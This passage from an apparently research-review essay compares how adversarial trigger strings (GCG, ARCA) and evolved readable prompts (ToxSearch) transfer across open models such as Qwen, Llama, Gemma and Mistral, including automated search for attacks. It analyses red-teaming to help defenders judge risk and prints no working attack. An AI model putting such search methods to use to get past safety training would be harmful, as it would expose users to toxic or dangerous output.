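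In the experiments, the strings transferred unevenly. Strings optimized for one request worked on many other requests to Qwen 2.5 but on few to Llama 3.2. Some failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. Strings optimized on Llama 3.2, the better aligned of the two models, worked more often on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama.

This fits Meade and colleagues' data, where fine-tuned models were the most susceptible to triggers from other models. It also suggests that a developer who tests a well-aligned model with triggers from weaker ones will underestimate the risk.

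A string was slightly more likely to work on requests similar in meaning to the one it came from, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. Requests that a model was already less inclined to refuse were easier to attack. The 2019 experiments have no comparable result because GPT-2 had never learned to refuse anything.

### Token search in 2025 and 2026

Token search still works on current open models, and it has improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, including on a model trained by its developers to resist adversarial inputs. *Claudini* argues that every defence should be tested against an automated effort of this kind. A model's good score against GCG or ARCA is therefore no longer good evidence that no string works on it, much as Vicuna's good score against ARCA stopped being good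 evidence when GCG appeared.

GCG's success varies between models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests a training method meant to keep an unwanted trait, such as giving dangerous answers about sports or finance, out of a model's normal behaviour. The researchers used GCG to look for a 20-token instruction that would bring the trait back. The search succeeded on Gemma and OLMo but not on Qwen. They tried only one kind of search, so a better algorithm might have succeeded on Qwen.

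Nonsense strings no longer clearly outperform readable attacks. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 tests without a filter, GCG did slightly better than the readable attacks on Vicuna, but on the newer Qwen 2.5 one readable method succeeded about three times as often as GCG. These tests, like most recent ones, measure whether a model helps with a harmful request, while fewer studies measure whether it writes toxic text.

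*ToxSearch*, by Shelar and Desell, measures toxicity, but with readable prompts and no gradients. They evolved questions against Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 437 that drew the most toxic replies. They then put the same questions to six other open models and scored the replies from 0 to 1 with Perspective API.

| Model | Average toxicity of replies |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in the search) | 0.34 |
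| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2, two smaller versions | 0.16 and 0.19 |

The average fell by between 30% and 54%, so readable prompts lose much of their effect on other models too. The smaller Llama models come from the same developer as the model used in the search, but they were among the hardest to provoke, partly because they often refused. The researchers counted 44% of one version's replies and 26% of the other's as refusals or otherwise invalid, compared with 6% for the original model and none for Qwen.

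Part of the drop probably comes from how the questions were selected. The search sampled one reply to each question and kept the questions with the highest scores, so it kept some only because Llama 3.1 happened to give an unusually toxic reply. Llama 3.1's average would probably also have fallen if it had been asked the same questions again. Shelar and Desell would need a second set of replies from Llama 3.1 to tell how much of the drop came from changing models.

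A developer can also get toxic text without any search. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tested several open models with ordinary toxic and non-toxic prompts. Toxic prompts often drew toxic replies from every model, though less often from versions trained to follow instructions. Non-toxic prompts mostly drew non-toxic replies. These results are a useful baseline for any claim of transfer, because if a trigger containing slurs draws abuse from five models, the slurs alone might have done the same.

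### What transfer means for the three views

He and Glass's case for training on found strings doesn't depend on transfer, because a developer searches and retrains the same model. Poor transfer does add work, because developers can't share one list of triggers and need a new search for each new version of a model. If strings transferred well, a developer could reuse old ones to test a new model, as Jones and colleagues did with GPT-3. But the fact that a string works on two models doesn't show that training one of them against it would make that model safer on ordinary messages.

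Many of the strings work on just one model, as we would expect if they exploited accidents of its weights. This supports the view that they only show brittleness. However, a string can also fail to transfer because a few of its tokens suit only the original model, while the rest exploit something that both models learned. Wallace and colleagues' "why" trigger, for instance, worked better on another model once they had deleted some of its tokens. Good transfer does not rule out brittleness either. The GPT-2 trigger worked on two models, but ordinary users of either would almost never have typed it.

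Supporters of natural triggers can't assume that readable prompts transfer better than nonsense strings. *ToxSearch* found that its prompts were much less effective on other models, and it didn't test nonsense strings on the same models for comparison. Transfer matters less to the supporters' argument, which is based on what people type. If a chatbot's users are likely to ask a question that draws an insult, its developer should fix the problem even if every other chatbot answers politely.
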